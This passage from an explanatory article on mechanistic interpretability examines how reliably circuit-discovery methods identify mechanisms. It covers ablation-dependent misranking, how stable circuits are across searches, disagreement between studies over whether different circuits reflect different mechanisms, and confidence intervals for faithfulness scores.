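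Mean ablation tests which parts the model needs, but not whether the researcher has interpreted them correctly. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests the interpretation too. The researcher first writes down a hypothesis about what each part of the circuit represents. The test then replaces each activation with its value on another prompt that should be equivalent under this hypothesis, and does the same for the inputs to each part. Parts outside the circuit can take their values from any prompt. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

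For example, a researcher might claim that a head carries only the last digit of the first operand. To test this, they could run the model on "347 + 231 =" but replace the head's output with its output from "127 + 585 =", since 347 and 127 both end in 7. If the head also carries the hundreds digit, the answer may change. An ordinary faithfulness test would miss the mistake because it leaves the head untouched.

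The sparse circuits fall short of this standard, because the mean ablations don't test what each node represents. Gao and colleagues did check their descriptions of three circuits by hand, with patching. They also used one circuit to predict that the model would make errors on long lists. To decide whether a list is nested, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens, so a long list should dilute the signal. The full model did fail on longer lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A successful prediction like this supports the interpretation itself, which a faithfulness score cannot do.

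### When the worse circuit scores higher

A score that depends on the ablation might still rank circuits correctly. Geng and colleagues tested this with pairs of equally large circuits for the same task. Four tasks used pretrained language models, including the name and greater-than tasks in GPT-2 small. Ten others used small models with known circuits. On 100 prompts, they measured faithfulness as the negative of the average KL divergence between the model's output probabilities and the circuit's:

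KL = Σ p(model) × ln( p(model) / p(circuit) )

The sum runs over all possible output tokens, and KL is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. On 100 other prompts, they counted how often the circuit gave the full model's answer. For greater-than, they instead counted how often it gave a year later than the start year. The replacement values in this held-out test always came from other prompts, while the faithfulness score used values from other prompts, means or zeros. They call a pair of circuits misranked if the one that did worse on the held-out prompts had the higher faithfulness score.

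On the four pretrained-model tasks, they compared pairs of circuits found by the same automated search method. When the faithfulness score also used values from other prompts, it misranked 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the search method. When it used zeros instead, it misranked 37.6 to 44.1 per cent. Among misranked pairs, the largest average loss in held-out performance was 11.75 percentage points, with zeros and Edge-SP, a search method that learns which connections to keep.

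No single ablation method was always the worst. Among circuits made by swapping connections, ablating with values from other prompts misranked 4.4 per cent of pairs on the greater-than task, while ablating with zeros misranked 53.4 per cent. On the name task, ablating with means misranked 24.7 per cent of pairs, compared with 19.5 per cent for zeros.

Many of the misrankings are small. Geng and colleagues counted any difference as a misranking, and one changed answer on the name task moves the result by a third of a point, since each held-out test used 100 prompts with three sets of replacement values. Among the swapped circuits for pretrained models, only 333 of 2,879 misrankings with values from other prompts involved a loss of at least 5 points, compared with 10,607 of 16,234 with zeros. The evidence that faithfulness can be badly wrong therefore comes mostly from zero ablation.

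The circuit with more matching answers is not always the better account of the model. Suppose the model gives "578" a probability of 0.52 and "579" a probability of 0.48. A circuit with probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 gives a different answer, but its KL from the model is only 0.002. A circuit with 0.99 and 0.01 gives the same answer, but its KL is 1.52. Geng and colleagues would count the first circuit as worse on this prompt, although its probabilities are much closer to the model's. They acknowledge that answer matching and KL can disagree like this. Scores based on logit differences and on probabilities misranked a similar share of pairs, so KL alone does not cause the misrankings.

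Geng and colleagues think that ablation causes many of the failures, because components inside the circuit then receive unusual inputs. They took 100 misranked pairs and restored the full model's values at some of the connections outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a set of connections where restoring the values corrected the ranking, including on new prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of connections was enough. They tried up to 50 sets for each pair, and note that the restored values may supply information that the circuit would not compute by itself. The experiment therefore supports their explanation but doesn't provide a better score. For now, the practical check is to compare circuits on held-out prompts under several ablations, because a ranking that holds under all of them is less likely to depend on one kind of unusual input.

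### How much a circuit changes from one search to the next

Automated searches can also return different circuits for the same behaviour. Researchers usually measure the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) repeated circuit searches on GPT-2 small and two Llama models with 1 billion parameters. In one test, they searched again on each of 100 datasets drawn at random, with replacement, from the original prompts. The resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.561, compared with 0.799 when the prompts were paraphrased. The average for paraphrases leaves out subject–verb agreement, one of the three tasks, so these figures don't show that paraphrasing matters less than sampling.

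Part of the instability comes from the model. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small and found that it varied between prompts by about half its average size. Attribution patching, the faster approximation, added so much noise that the variation often exceeded the average. A search then keeps or drops each connection based on its score, so small changes near the cutoff can alter the circuit.

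The analyst's choices can matter even more. On the name task in one of the Llama models, two variants of attribution patching found circuits of nine and six connections with only one in common, an overlap of 1/14, or 0.071. However, each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on 69 per cent of the prompts, so neither explained the behaviour well.

In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) found a similar problem in attribution graphs like those for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Nine ways of pruning the same graph gave circuits with an average overlap of 0.33 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.35 in Llama 3.2 1B. Parekh chose settings that prune the graph in different ways, so circuits from more similar settings would overlap more. Parekh proposes keeping only the connections that survive all nine. In a test on 20 prompts, patching the nodes in these consensus circuits shifted the output 57 per cent as far as patching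 every node that appeared in any of the nine circuits. Patching an equal number of random nodes shifted it 20 per cent as far.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also distinguish instability, which more data may reduce, from non-identifiability, where several circuits fit equally well even with unlimited data. In an earlier study, Méloux and others listed every possible explanation in tiny networks trained on logical functions and found several error-free circuits for the same network.

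### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about what this variety means. Bayat Makou and colleagues searched for copying circuits using tokens from four frequency ranges, from rare to common, and a mixed set. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from different ranges had an average overlap of only 0.37. But when they took the connections shared by all the ranges and added those found for only one, accuracy on the other ranges rose 81 to 97 per cent as much as it did on that range. They conclude that the circuits are different samples of one mechanism.

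The control used small transformers trained to use one of two mechanisms depending on the first token. In the six models where separate ablations confirmed the split, connections specific to one mechanism did not help with the other, so the test can detect a real difference between mechanisms.

Mahale searched for circuits for the name task in GPT-2 small, using different combinations of search method, ablation, metric, size threshold and prompt sample. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of its connections. The circuits also led to contradictory descriptions, the most common placing the behaviour mainly in the early layers and the next most common in the late layers. With circuit size held fixed, descriptions differed in 27 per cent of pairs, compared with 42 per cent for random circuits, so the searches do find some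 structure in the model.

Mahale argues that these circuits are not interchangeable because they are "functionally uncorrelated". Pairs agreed on whether a prompt was right or wrong in 60 per cent of cases, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015. Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two circuits are each right 95 per cent of the time, chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. If their mistakes are independent, actual agreement is also 0.905 and kappa is zero, even though the circuits are both right on about 90 per cent of the prompts. Kappa measures whether two circuits make the same mistakes. Two imperfect copies of one mechanism could have a kappa of zero if each copy's mistakes come from the connections its search happened to drop.

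Bayat Makou and colleagues report the same statistic in an appendix. In all but the smallest model, their circuits agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of examples, but kappa was near zero for circuits from the same frequency range and 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different ranges. By Mahale's standard, even circuits found under the same conditions would count as uncorrelated. The two papers' results therefore differ much less than their conclusions do.

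The circuits also differ in accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one search method, with settings that gave accurate circuits in all but the smallest model. Mahale's circuits had between 10 and 10,000 connections, and their average accuracy ranged from 51 to 95 per cent depending on size. An accuracy of 51 per cent is about what guessing between two names would give, and a circuit that can't do the task isn't evidence of a second mechanism for it. But weak circuits are not the whole explanation, because kappa stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size.

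Neither study measures mechanism directly. Good transfer shows that a circuit works on other inputs, but two different mechanisms could both work on those inputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped the residual stream at the last token between prompts from different frequency ranges, and in all but the smallest model the output followed the source prompt at least 94 per cent of the time. These results are for the layer where the swap worked best, which was late in every model, and by then the stream may already hold the finished answer.

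A fairer comparison would use circuits of similar size and accuracy and compare the probabilities they assign as well as which answers they get right. When Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits from different frequency ranges this way, the probabilities of the right token had rank correlations of 0.37 to 0.77, so the circuits tended to give the right token low probability on the same examples. To test the mechanism itself, an experimenter could patch the same intermediate quantity, such as a carry, in both circuits and see whether their answers change in the same way.

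### How many prompts a score needs

A difference between two scores may also be chance. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives confidence intervals for any intervention score that lies between 0 and 1. With n randomly drawn tests and an error rate of δ, the margin on either side of the average is

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

At 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05), 100 tests give a margin of 0.136, so an observed faithfulness of 0.90 is compatible with a true value below 0.80. Reducing the margin to 0.05 takes 738 tests. The formula assumes the worst case, and comparing two circuits on the same prompts can often detect smaller differences.

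It also assumes that the experimenter fixes n in advance. Someone who keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good needs a wider interval. Asiaee's simplest interval for this case has a margin of 0.109 after 738 tests. A more complex one, which adapts to how much the scores vary, needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

Logit differences have no fixed limits, so Asiaee first converts them into a recovery score:

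recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

When scores are limited to the range from 0 to 1, values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1. This can hide a patch's harmful effects. If a patch scores 1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, the true average is 0, but the adjusted average is 0.5. The problem is visible in the individual results but not in the interval.

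The interval applies only to the chosen prompts and interventions. It doesn't account for switching from resampled values to zeros, which cut the accuracy of the Pythia agreement circuits by far more than any of these margins.
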